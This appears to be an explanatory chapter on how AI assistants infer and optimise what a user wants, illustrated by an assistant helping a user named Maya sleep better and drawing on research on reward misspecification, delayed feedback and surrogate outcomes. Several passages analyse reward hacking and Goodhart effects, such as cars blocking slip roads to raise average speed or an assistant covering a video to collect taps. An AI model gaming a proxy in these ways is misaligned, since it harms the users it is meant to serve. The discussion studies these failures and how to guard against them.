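Neither model can guarantee the right answer if it is wrong about the *discount rate*, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even a tiny error in this rate can leave the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. This can happen because some rewards have no effect on behaviour. Suppose a reward function adds reward when a person enters a situation and subtracts it when they leave, increased by exactly enough to offset the discounting. The two amounts cancel, so no amount of observation can rule out such rewards, however large they are. If the assistant's discount rate is slightly off, the amounts no longer cancel, and a small fraction of an enormous reward can outweigh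 everything the person cares about.

This is a worst case, and Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting which reward functions the method considers might avoid it. They also object to how Hong and colleagues measure error, because two reward functions can have nearly identical numbers and still rank all courses of action in opposite orders. The results are compatible, since Hong and colleagues bound the average error for people whose behaviour meets certain conditions, while Skalse and Abate show that the worst error has no bound in general. A better model of Maya will probably help, but a close match to her behaviour doesn't guarantee that the assistant has understood what she wants.

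### What happens when the assistant optimises the wrong measure

So far the assistant has only reached a false conclusion. If it also chooses its actions to raise the measure, it can make the measure less accurate. Taps might be a fair sign of benefit while the reminders are discreet. But an assistant that chooses its actions to get more taps could place the reminder over the video Maya is watching, and she would tap every time. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people make it a target. The earlier shopping chatbot, whose ratings rose while its customers' utility fell, is another example.

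A measure can be perfectly accurate and still do harm if it leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective counts only some of them. The person is better off with more of any attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources. Each attribute has a lowest possible level, and the machine keeps optimizing until it can't improve its objective.

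Their example is a recommendation system whose designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The system counts only revenue and quality. If those two start at 1 each and the others at 7, the numbers could develop like this:

| Stage | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Objective | Total value |
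|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system does good at first, so it would pass an early evaluation. The final step adds about 0.1 to its objective and takes 2 away from the things the objective leaves out.

The machine wouldn't settle in a state where an omitted attribute was still above its lowest level, because it could raise its objective by reducing that attribute a little and spending the freed resources on an attribute that the objective includes. All the omitted attributes therefore end up at their lowest levels.

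The size of the loss depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can become arbitrarily large if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, and if pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. The second condition is common, because it typically holds when each further improvement in an attribute is worth less or takes more resources than the last.

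Suppose Maya's assistant measures her hours of sleep perfectly but doesn't count evenings with her friends. It can't do much damage if it can only send reminders, but if it also manages her calendar, it could decline one invitation after another, each time for a few more minutes of sleep. The theorem assumes that giving up an omitted attribute always frees resources for the others, which isn't always true. If seeing her friends helps Maya relax and sleep, even an assistant that counts only sleep would do better by keeping some of those evenings.

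### Staying close to behaviour that already works

Designers rarely choose a measure that is useless from the start, and *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking with this in mind. The definition starts from a *base policy*, which is some existing way of behaving. A reward is a *correlated proxy* if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. *Reward hacking* occurs when a system optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did.

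In one simulation, a few self-driving cars try to improve traffic, using average speed as the proxy. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But cars trained to maximise average speed learn to block the slip roads, which keeps motorway traffic flowing freely while the drivers behind them wait indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation seen in ordinary driving contained no information about it.

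The remedy is to penalise the system for reaching situations that were rare under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are in standard deviations, relative to the base policy. χ² (chi-squared divergence) measures how far the new mix of situations and actions departs from the old one, and it grows very quickly when the system often encounters situations or takes actions that were rare under the base policy. When r = 0.6, a modest change that raises the proxy by 0.5 with χ² = 0.25 raises the true reward by at least 0.17. For a drastic change that raises the proxy by 1 with χ² = 4, the lower bound is −1, so the true reward may fall.

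The penalty applies to situations as well as actions because small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A system that gave only slightly less insulin each time still brought patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Maya's assistant could also change her life a great deal over a year without doing anything unusual on any one evening.

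The table gives the true reward in five tests. Higher is better, and each row has its own scale.

| Test | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
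| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy without the penalty always produced worse results than the base policy. The penalty always prevented this, but the improvement over the base policy varied. In traffic and glucose control, the penalised system achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic simulation it achieved only 11%.

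These were all simulations, and the chatbot's "true reward" was a larger reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues also reported results for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and choosing a strength that way requires knowing the true reward. Their theory recommends a strength, but it depends on r, and estimating r takes some evidence about true benefit, which for Maya would have to come from outcomes.

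### What the defences can't catch

The obvious way to fix the tap example is to consider more hypotheses. Suppose the assistant gives a 50% probability to "the reminders help and she taps on 70%", and 25% each to "they don't help and she taps on 30%" and "they don't help and she taps on 60% to clear the screen". After 18 taps in 30, its belief that the reminders help is still 50%, instead of 99.4%. After 180 taps in 300, that belief falls below 1%.

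That last result is too optimistic, however. Maya would want to clear her screen whether or not the reminders helped, so the assistant should also consider the possibility that they help and she taps on 60% of them. No number of taps can then distinguish between the two possibilities. With the wider set of hypotheses, the assistant is no longer falsely confident, but it still doesn't know whether the reminders work.

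Modelling a person's irrationality correctly still helps. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that inference about simulated people suffered far more when the method treated them all as noisily rational than when it had a correct model of their irrationality. But some hypotheses make the same predictions about everything a person does. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he thinks he would relapse anyway. The hypothesis that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour very well, and observing him in endless imaginary situations wouldn't refute it.

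Adding a good signal doesn't correct a misread one if the misread one appears stronger. Suppose Maya had worn her watch on those 30 nights and averaged exactly 6 hours 30 minutes, her usual amount. With the earlier assumptions (a 30-minute effect and an hour of scatter), that would be evidence of about 43 to 1 against the reminders helping. But an assistant that multiplied the two pieces of evidence would still have odds of 161/43, or about 3.8 to 1, in favour. It would be 79% sure that the reminders help, and after four such months the odds would exceed 200 to 1.

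The assistant should treat the conflict as a reason to doubt what it assumed about taps. Its developers could use watch data from many users to separate those for whom reminders work from those for whom they don't, then compare how often each group taps. If both groups tap on 60% of reminders, the assistant should give taps no weight. This comparison won't reveal an error that the two signals share. For example, if the watch records lying still with a phone as sleep, a reminder that keeps Maya quietly scrolling in bed could score well on both. The comparison also won't reveal the loss of something that neither signal measures, such as her evenings with friends.

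Checking predictions against results can expose a wrong model even when the assistant has no better one. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, so a separate check is needed to see whether the winning one fits the data. That hypothesis predicted 21 taps in 30 reminders and Maya made 18, which could easily be chance. Over 300 reminders it predicts 210 taps, and 180, the same rate as 18 in 30, would be nearly four standard deviations too low. More data helps here only because the assistant is checking the hypothesis's fit rather than comparing it with the others. But if Maya had cleared her screen 70% of the time, the false hypothesis would have passed every check on taps.

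A check against a verified outcome is harder to pass by accident. If the reminders help, Maya should average about seven hours of sleep, and 30 nights at 6 hours 30 minutes would be a clear warning. But good predictions don't prove that the assistant understands her. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model that attributes the work to a liking for boring tasks is right 99% of the time, and a model that includes the goal but gets a few details wrong could score lower. An accuracy score also leaves out results that nobody recorded.

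The last defence is to limit how hard the assistant pursues any measure. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty does this, but it compares every change with the base policy, so harm that already occurs under that policy can continue. The penalty also requires the measure to correlate positively with the outcome it stands for. If Maya taps only to clear the screen, her taps don't correlate with her sleep, and the bound gives no guarantee about her sleep.

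Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two other limits. The first is for the machine to leave every attribute its objective omits unchanged. Any gain in the objective would then be a real gain, but the machine would have to know what those attributes are. The second is for the person to revise the objective regularly. This guarantees improvement if the objective always counts what she currently cares about most, the machine doesn't waste resources, and it changes the world slowly compared with how fast she can react. Maya could review her assistant's goals once a month and add her friends. But if she takes half a year to notice that her friends have stopped inviting her, she will have approved the same goals six times by then.

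## What goes wrong when results arrive weeks later?

Maya's watch gives the assistant her sleep time by morning, but most results take longer to arrive. Suppose the assistant also suggests that Maya get up at the same time every day, including weekends. It will count this advice as a success on the day she first says that her sleep is no longer a problem. Until then, the advice has a *pending outcome*, a result that the assistant hasn't observed yet and that could still be a success or a failure.

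An assistant that counts pending outcomes as failures will undervalue advice that works slowly. If it counts only the results it already has, it will mostly see the quick ones. It also has to keep advising Maya before it knows how its first suggestion turned out. By the time the result arrives, she may have a new job, a new baby or a different idea of what she wants.

### A success that hasn't happened yet

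Suppose advice of this kind eventually works for half of the people who receive it, and the delay for those people follows an exponential distribution with an average of 30 days. If the advice hasn't worked for one of them yet, the chance that it will work in the next day is the same however long they have already waited. The chance that it still hasn't worked for them after t days is exp(−t/30).

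After 10 days, the chance that an eventual success has not yet arrived is about 0.72, so only 28% of the eventual successes have arrived. Since half of the people will eventually succeed, 14% of all the people show success by then. An assistant that counted everyone else as a failure would estimate the advice's success rate at 14% instead of 50%.

To do better, the assistant has to work out how probable a pending case is. Let p be the share of people for whom the advice eventually works. Someone can still be pending on day t because the advice will never work for them, which has probability 1 − p, or because it will work but hasn't yet, which has probability p·exp(−t/30). Together,

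P(pending on day t) = 1 − p + p·exp(−t/30)

With p = 0.5 and t = 10, the chance that a case is still pending is 0.5 + 0.358 = 0.858. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a pending case will still succeed is 0.358/0.858, or 42%. Ten days without a success should therefore lower the assistant's estimate of the chance of success only from 50% to 42%.

| Day | People who show success | Chance that a pending case still succeeds |
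|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 10 | 14% | 42% |
| 30 | 32% | 27% |
| 60 | 43% | 12% |
| 90 | 48% | 5% |

The assistant can also use this formula to estimate p. If 100 people received the advice ten days ago and 14 have reported success, the value of p that makes this result most probable is 14/(100 × 0.283), or 0.49. In effect, each person counts as 0.283 of a completed case, because that is the chance an eventual success had of being reported within ten days.

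Advertisers have worked on this problem for years, since a purchase can follow a click by weeks. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) added a model of the delay to the usual model of whether a customer buys. The method counts a case as a failure if the customer has gone longer than the predicted delay without buying, and leaves the case out if it is too early to tell. The formula above does this gradually, counting a pending case as 3% of a completed one after a day and as 95% after 90 days.

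### When the assumed delay is wrong

If the assistant ignores pending cases and averages only the results that have arrived, it will often be averaging only successes. Maya might announce that her sleep problem is over, but she is unlikely to announce that it will never be over. Vernade, Cappé and Perchet (2017), in *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions*, point out that such an average stays at 100% for every option, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

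The successes that have arrived so far also make the delay seem shorter than it is. In the example, those that arrive within the first ten days take 4.7 days on average, because the slower ones are still missing. An assistant that took 4.7 days as the true average would think that 88% of all successes had arrived by day 10. It would then estimate the success rate at 16%, which is hardly better than the estimate with no correction.

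The assistant can avoid this by estimating the success rate and the delay together, with pending cases included. *Adaptive Experimentation with Delayed Binary Feedback* (2022) does this while an experiment is still running. It treats eventual success and delay as two hidden quantities and estimates them by expectation-maximisation, which fills in the pending cases with the current best guess, re-estimates both quantities, and repeats.

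Early data may not be enough to tell whether advice rarely works or just takes a long time to work. Advice that works for half of people after an average of 60 days shows success in 7.7% of cases by day 10. Advice that works for a quarter of people after an average of 30 days shows it in 7.1%. The difference is clearer by day 90, when the figures are 39% and 24%. If the assistant assumed an average of 30 days when the truth was 60, it would estimate on day 10 that the first kind of advice works for 27% of people instead of 50%.

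The mistake is worse when different kinds of advice have different delays. Suppose that getting up at a fixed time works for 50% of people, after an average of 30 days, while leaving the phone in another room works for only 30%, after an average of five days. By day 10, 26% of the people given the phone advice report success, compared with 14% of those told to get up at a fixed time. The phone advice looks better although it helps fewer people in the end. If the assistant corrects both figures using the 30-day delay, it correctly estimates that a fixed getting-up time works for 50% of people, but it estimates 92% for the phone advice.

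Delays in advertising vary widely too. Vernade, Cappé and Perchet report from Chapelle's data that 35% of purchases came within an hour, while about 13% came from advertisements more than two weeks old. No single exponential distribution fits both figures, since one with 35% of purchases in the first hour would have almost none after a day. Chapelle's exponential model still fitted reasonably well, particularly when the delay could depend on the context. An assistant would likewise need to estimate a separate delay for each kind of advice, and would need enough past cases of each to do so.

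Some pending cases will also never resolve because the user doesn't report the outcome. If Maya starts sleeping well and never mentions it, the model will gradually come to treat her success as a failure. The assistant needs to ask her, because no delay distribution can fix this on its own.

### Choosing again before the first result is known

An assistant can't stop helping Maya for a month after each suggestion while it waits for the result. Advertising systems that update constantly have the same difficulty. According to *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling*, they either wait a long time for purchases or record each case as a failure at once and add a duplicate marked as a success if a purchase follows. Waiting makes the data more accurate but less fresh.

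*Bandit* theory can measure how much reward a learner loses by acting before results arrive. A bandit problem is a series of choices between options in which the learner sees the result only of the option it chose. Theorists measure a method by its *regret*, the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that the price depends on whether the options stay the same. If each option has a fixed success rate, delay adds a limited amount to the regret:

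regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + sum over options of (gap × most results outstanding at once)

Suppose the assistant chooses each day between two suggestions that work 60% and 50% of the time, a gap of 0.1, and every result, good or bad, arrives after 30 days. At most 30 results are outstanding at once, so the delay leads to at most 0.1 × 30 = 3 fewer successes on average than if results arrived immediately. This limit covers the whole run, whether it lasts one year or ten.

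If results can change in any way, delay multiplies the guaranteed limit on regret instead of adding to it. Without delay, this limit typically grows with the square root of the number of choices made. With 30 results outstanding, it is √31, or about 5.6, times as high. Joulani and colleagues did not prove that this factor is unavoidable when the learner sees only the chosen option's result. Later work, summarised by Vernade, György and Mann (2020) in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, gives a lower limit, in which delay adds a term that grows with the square root of the delay times the number of choices made.

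Joulani and colleagues' queueing method, designed for fixed success rates, keeps the results for each option in a queue and repeats the current suggestion until a result for it arrives. This requires failures to be reported as well as successes. Vernade, Cappé and Perchet handle the harder case where silence may mean either failure or delay. They assume the learner knows the delay distribution and count each past choice as a fraction of a case, as in the day-10 example. Their method picks the option whose estimated success rate plus a margin for uncertainty is highest. The margin is wider when more of the evidence is still outstanding, so the method doesn't dismiss slow options too early.

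Delay does not change the best achievable long-run growth of regret if the learner keeps looking for results however late they come. Learning becomes harder if the learner stops looking after a fixed time, because the differences between success rates appear smaller. For example, with an average delay of 30 days, an assistant that stops checking after 30 days sees only 63% of the successes. Success rates of 50% and 40% then look like 32% and 25%, which shrinks the gap from 10 points to about 6.

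These results are reassuring for a company with millions of users, but Vernade, Cappé and Perchet's simulations ran for 10,000 choices, which would take 27 years of daily suggestions to Maya. The theory also assumes that the assistant knows which choice produced each result. If Maya sleeps better in week five, after four different suggestions, the assistant has to work out which helped.

### Which facts are worth remembering?

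An assistant's memory has the same problem, and the assistant decides what to store often enough to test a solution. *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies which facts from a conversation an assistant should store. For example, when Maya mentions that her sister is visiting in March, the assistant must either store this or skip it. The memory holds a fixed number of facts, and once it is full, each new fact replaces the oldest.

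The assistant can learn whether a fact is useful only if it stores the fact. Theorists call this *apple tasting*, because a shopper finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. It is an example of *selective feedback*, evidence that exists only for the options the assistant chose. A stored fact's label starts at 0 and changes to 1 when a later message calls for the fact, the assistant retrieves it, and a language model confirms that it helps with the answer. If the label is still 0, the fact may be useless, or nobody may have needed it yet.

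Ji and colleagues assign a reward for storing a useful fact and penalties for storing a useless one and for skipping a useful one, scaled so that the three amounts add up to 1. Storing a fact is then worthwhile when its chance of being used is at least equal to the penalty for storing a useless one. If that penalty is 0.2, the assistant should store any fact with at least a 20% chance of being used.

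Their algorithm, Warm-Start UCB (UCB stands for upper confidence bound), works as follows:

1. It learns a scoring rule from other users' facts. The rule represents each fact as a list of numbers and predicts its chance of being used from a weighted sum of them.
2. For each new fact from the current user, it adds a margin for uncertainty to the prediction, and stores the fact if the total reaches the threshold.
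3. It gives each stored fact a fixed waiting period. A fact that gets used in that time keeps the label 1. Any other fact gets a 0, even if a use comes later.
4. It updates the weights with the current user's labels, starting from the weights learned from other users.

The waiting period misses late uses, so the algorithm lowers the threshold. If 80% of uses come within the period, a fact with a 20% chance of ever being used has only a 16% chance of being counted as 1, and the threshold drops to 16%. Facts still in their waiting period count as 0 unless they have already been used, and the algorithm widens the margin to allow for this. The margin favours storing because the assistant learns nothing from a fact it skips. Under the proof's assumptions, the algorithm very probably stores every fact that the ideal rule would store, so its only mistakes are storing useless facts.

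The guarantee covers T facts, each described by d numbers. Let ε be the error in the starting weights, m the waiting period and κ the share of uses that come within it. If ε is small enough, then with high probability and ignoring constants and logarithms,

regret ≤ the smaller of T × ε and (d√T + m × d)/κ

The first expression applies early, when the algorithm relies on other users and loses about ε per fact. The second grows more slowly than the number of facts, so the average loss per fact approaches zero. Delay mainly adds a fixed amount, m × d, much as in Joulani and colleagues' result for fixed success rates.

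But the long-run part of the guarantee is of little use for a single user, because it can take a very long time to apply. The lists of numbers that represent text often contain hundreds or thousands of entries. With d = 1,000 and 2,450 facts, d√T alone is about 49,000, but the algorithm can make at most 2,450 mistakes.

Ji and colleagues tested the algorithm on two sets of generated conversations with 20 simulated users each. In the longer set, a user had about 150 sessions and 2,450 facts, and only 20% of the facts were ever used. Those facts were first used an average of 30 sessions after they came up, by which time the assistant had made decisions about roughly 500 more. For the longer set, the table shows the percentage of useful retrievals for which the fact was still in memory.

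| Method | Room for 120 facts | Room for 500 | Room for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 20.2 | 50.8 | 73.8 |
| Best version with GPT-5-mini deciding | 19.7 | 45.6 | 63.5 |
| Learn from this user only | 20.8 | 51.2 | 74.4 |
| Learn from other users only | 24.7 | 55.2 | 75.0 |
| Warm-Start UCB | 25.2 | 56.1 | 76.5 |
| Perfect knowledge of later use | 54.3 | 97.5 | 100 |

Warm-Start UCB did best, but most of its advantage came from other users. At these three memory sizes, learning from the current user alone beat storing everything by only about half a point, and combining it with what was learned from other users added 0.5 to 1.4 points. With room for 250 facts, the rule learned from other users did slightly better when it stayed fixed. The two methods that learned from the current user improved over time relative to storing everything, so the results were informative, but they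 were few and came late.

The experiments support the general approach more than they support the theorem, because Ji and colleagues tuned the threshold and the margin instead of calculating them from the theory. They also checked the labels on 113 pairs of facts from five users. Facts that the labelling process had confirmed scored an average of 0.48 out of 1 for how much they appeared in an assistant's answers, compared with 0.12 for unconfirmed facts. GPT-5-mini both wrote and judged the answers.

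As with the memory systems described earlier, a label of 1 means that an answer was useful, not that something happened in the user's life. The algorithm could in principle learn from verified outcomes instead, but these would be rarer than uses of a fact and would probably take longer to arrive.

### How quickly should the assistant forget?

The methods so far assume that Maya stays the same. Suppose the assistant suggests in January that she get up at the same time every day, she starts working night shifts in February, and in March she reports that the advice worked. Her report is true, but it mostly describes the period when she worked days. If the assistant treats it as current evidence, it may suggest a 7 a.m. alarm even though she now goes to bed at 8 a.m.

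When the user can change, the assistant pays for delay again after every change. Vernade, György and Mann show that for a learner that relies only on final results, the unavoidable regret in the worst case includes a term of about

(number of changes + 1) × delay

If results take 30 days to arrive and Maya changes every 90 days, the assistant spends about a third of its time without any results from Maya as she is now. If she changes every 30 days, every result is out of date when it arrives and the assistant can't learn anything. In the simulations, the best option changed three times in 8,000 choices. At long delays, even a method that knew exactly when each change happened kept losing at a steady rate, because it still had to wait for new results after each change.

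The usual way to keep up with a changing user is to forget old evidence, for instance by learning only from recent advice. A short memory drops outdated evidence about Maya sooner, but it can also discard a piece of advice before its result arrives. Suppose the assistant makes one suggestion a day, and the ones that work again take an average of 30 days to show a result. The last column counts the suggestions, weighting each by the chance that its result would have arrived by now if it had worked.

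| Advice the assistant remembers | Time to drop all evidence about the old Maya | Evidence available, in completed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Last 14 days | 14 days | 3 of 14 |
| Last 30 days | 30 days | 11 of 30 |
| Last 90 days | 90 days | 62 of 90 |
| Last 180 days | 180 days | 151 of 180 |

With a two-week memory, the assistant holds only 3 completed cases, compared with 14 if results arrived immediately. It has hardly any evidence about anything with slow results, so it will tend to favour advice that works within days. A six-month memory gives it plenty of evidence, but months after the user changes jobs, much of that evidence may still be about her life before the change.

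In Ji and colleagues' longer test, a small memory can lose evidence before it's needed. Each session adds about 16 new facts, so an assistant that stores everything and has room for 120 facts loses each one after about seven sessions. The average useful fact isn't needed until 30 sessions after it appears. Choosing facts more carefully keeps each one longer, but the algorithm doesn't account for changes in the user's needs, a problem Ji and colleagues leave to future work.

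The best memory length depends on how often the user changes. When Vernade, György and Mann tested three lengths with no delay in results, the shortest never settled on a good option, while lengths above about 1,000 choices gave much more variable results because they mixed evidence from before and after a change. Their formula for a good length requires knowing the number of changes in advance, and nobody has a good estimate of that number for personal assistants. Xuan, Wu and colleagues note in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) that real-world studies of assistants that act unprompted rarely capture how preferences change over several sessions.

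Unlike an advertising system, Maya's assistant can learn about the night shifts directly from her. It can then immediately stop relying on its old conclusions about her mornings while keeping what it knows about her coffee. It should also keep a dated note of each suggestion and her circumstances at the time until the result arrives, even after the suggestion no longer affects its advice. When she reports in March that the January advice worked, the assistant can record this as evidence about what works for her on day shifts, which will be useful again if she goes back to them.

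Vernade, György and Mann propose learning faster after a change by using an early signal whose relationship to the final result stays the same. Their method uses only recent data to estimate which suggestions produce the signal, but all past data to estimate what the signal predicts. In their simulations, it learned even when the delay was half as long as the time between changes. It also worked when the final result depended slightly on something other than the signal. When that dependence was stronger and there was no delay, the method could settle on the wrong option.

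## Can an early sign stand in for a late result?

Suppose Maya wants to feel well rested six months from now, and the assistant has suggested that she get up at the same time every day. Within two weeks, her watch can show whether she falls asleep faster. If falling asleep faster now leads to feeling rested later, the assistant can start learning whether its suggestion is working before the six months are up. The early measurement is then a *surrogate*, which means it is used to predict a later outcome.

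A surrogate has to do more than correlate with the outcome. People who fall asleep quickly probably do feel more rested on average, but the assistant wants to know what its advice will do. For that, the advice must affect the late outcome only through the early signs. Imagine two users with the same background who fall asleep equally fast after two weeks, one of whom got the advice. If the surrogate is valid, they should have the same chance of feeling rested in six months. Writing z for the early signs, and x, a and y for context, advice and outcome as before, the condition is

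P(y | z, x, a) = P(y | z, x)

The condition for using early signs in place of a late outcome is that, once the assistant knows those signs and the context, knowing whether the person got the advice doesn't improve its prediction of the outcome. Ross Prentice proposed this condition in 1989 for medical trials, where doctors often measure tumour size instead of survival, which takes too long to observe.

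*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) distinguishes two ways the condition can fail. The advice may affect the late outcome in ways that don't go through the early signs, or something else may influence both the early signs and the late outcome.

### The surrogate index

One early sign rarely captures everything that advice does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several signs into a single forecast of the late outcome. They start with two sets of data, each missing something. The first comes from an experiment, so it shows who got the advice and what their early signs were, but not how things turned out. The second comes from other people, often in the past, and shows early signs and late outcomes but not who got the advice. The method has three steps:

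1. In the second set, fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early signs and the person's background.
2. Use that model to predict the late outcome of everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average prediction for people who didn't get the advice from the average for people who did.

If the model is a simple weighted sum, this comes to

predicted late effect = sum over early signs of (effect of the advice on the sign × weight of the sign)

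Suppose earlier users rated how rested they felt after six months on a scale from 0 to 10. Falling asleep 10 minutes sooner in the first two weeks was associated with a rating 0.5 points higher, and waking up one fewer time a night with a rating 0.4 points higher. In a new experiment, a fixed wake-up time helps people fall asleep 6 minutes sooner and wake up 0.5 fewer times a night. The predicted effect after six months is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5 points.

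This prediction relies on three assumptions. The experiment must be a fair comparison, which random assignment ensures. The early signs must meet Prentice's condition. And the same early signs and background must lead to the same late outcomes in both groups of people. If the earlier users were students and the new ones have small children, falling asleep quickly may lead to different late outcomes in the two groups.

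Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme of the late 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside, the experiment assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group, and researchers followed them for 36 quarters, or nine years. The programme raised the average employment rate over that period by 6.4 percentage points. For the test, Athey and colleagues used only the early results from Riverside and estimated the link between early and late results from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego.

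| Early data used | Average effect so far, in points | Surrogate index, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 quarters | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 quarters | 8.5 | 6.4 |

Assuming that the effect in the first six quarters would last would have overestimated the long-term effect by more than 80%. Riverside encouraged people to take any job they could find, which produced large early gains that later faded. The index was much more accurate because it used data from the other three places on how well early employment predicts employment years later.

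The test is encouraging, but choosing six quarters required knowing the late result. With three quarters of data, the index gave 4.2 points, and an analyst couldn't have told from those data that it was worth waiting for more. Athey and colleagues could check Prentice's condition only because the late results existed. After one quarter, being in the programme still predicted 5.2 points of employment that the early signs didn't account for. After six quarters, this had fallen to 0.4 points, which could be chance. Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions have no testable consequences when nobody has seen advice and late outcomes together, which is the ordinary case.

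The data failed the comparability check. People in Riverside worked about one percentage point less than people elsewhere with the same background and first six quarters. The estimate may still have been accurate because a difference that affects everyone in the experiment equally cancels out when one group's result is subtracted from the other's. The difference would bias the estimate only if it were larger for people with good early signs than for people with bad ones.

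Athey and colleagues checked how much the answer depends on the assumptions by calculating what six quarters of data could establish without them. The effect could be anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points without Prentice's condition, and from −7.6 to +19.4 points without comparability. Both ranges include zero, so in either case the data couldn't settle whether the programme helped people find work.

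"The Surrogate Index" proposes building a library of surrogate indices that have matched late results in several studies, so that a later study of a similar programme could rely on one of them. The developers of Maya's assistant could similarly learn an index from thousands of users and use it as a starting point for her. But an index that is right on average can be wrong for Maya, who may fall asleep quickly and still wake up tired.

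### How a good early sign can predict the wrong direction

Suppose each ten minutes sooner that a person falls asleep really does add 0.5 points to their rating of how rested they feel. Maya asks about a sedative that helps people fall asleep ten minutes sooner but also leaves them groggy, which directly lowers that rating by 0.8 points.

predicted effect = 1 × 0.5 = +0.5

true effect = 1 × 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3

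The assistant would recommend something that makes Maya feel worse. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves an early sign that is associated with a better outcome, yet makes the outcome worse. More data on sleep onset would only make the assistant more confident in the +0.5.

A second early sign could solve the problem. Suppose the assistant also asks Maya how groggy she feels in the morning. If each point of grogginess lowers the index by 0.4 and the sedative adds two points of grogginess, the index gives 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, the correct answer. This is the main reason Athey and colleagues prefer several surrogates to one. In their example, clicks may predict purchases as long as advertisements are informative, but a clickbait advertisement attracts clicks from people who have no interest in the product. Time spent on the seller's website helps to distinguish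 the two kinds of advertisement. Somebody still has to think of measuring grogginess, and the earlier data must include enough groggy people to estimate its effect.

The early sign may also have less influence than it seems. Perhaps only 0.2 of the 0.5 points comes from falling asleep faster, and the rest appears because people with calm lives both fall asleep quickly and feel rested. A treatment that speeds onset by one unit then adds 0.2 points, so a direct harm of 0.3 points would make it harmful overall. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* describes how such a common cause makes surrogates overestimate late effects. On a platform, short-term engagement could rise while long-term retention falls. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) also tries to adapt the method to unmeasured common causes, so researchers are still working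 on this problem.

### Does this happen in practice?

Online platforms have the most experience with early and late results, because they run thousands of experiments a year and can continue only a few for long. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on after a day of discussion. Most of them thought early and late effects rarely point in opposite directions. In 200 Netflix experiments, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Microsoft researchers couldn't find any experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

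This is evidence against being too suspicious of early signs, but it has limits. Sigerson and colleagues point out that companies stop experiments that look very bad, so nobody learns whether those would have recovered, and that there is little published systematic evidence. Two months is also short compared with the time Maya might need to change how she sleeps.

The participants named content quality as one of the areas where reversals are more common, along with aggressive charging in games and some experiments on prices. These are the cases they cite that concern quality:

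| Change | Early result | Late result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Time spent falls at first | Time spent is higher than in the control group after a year |
| Facebook removes several quality measures from its ranking for a random group | Views up about 0.4% after a month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| YouTube ranks "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group after three months |
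| Bing makes its search results worse on purpose | People put more effort into refining their searches | People come back less often |

In each case, the version that was worse for users looked better at first, or at least kept them busier. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) describes a similar case from 2012, when YouTube began to optimise for watch time as well as clicks. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long term.

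To study why such effects take so long, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) at Google tested whether people who see poor advertisements learn to ignore them, in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. A long experiment alone doesn't answer this, because showing more advertisements immediately changes the number of clicks, which can hide a small change in habits. So they treated two groups differently for about three months, then showed both the same advertisements. Any remaining difference had to come from what people had learned.

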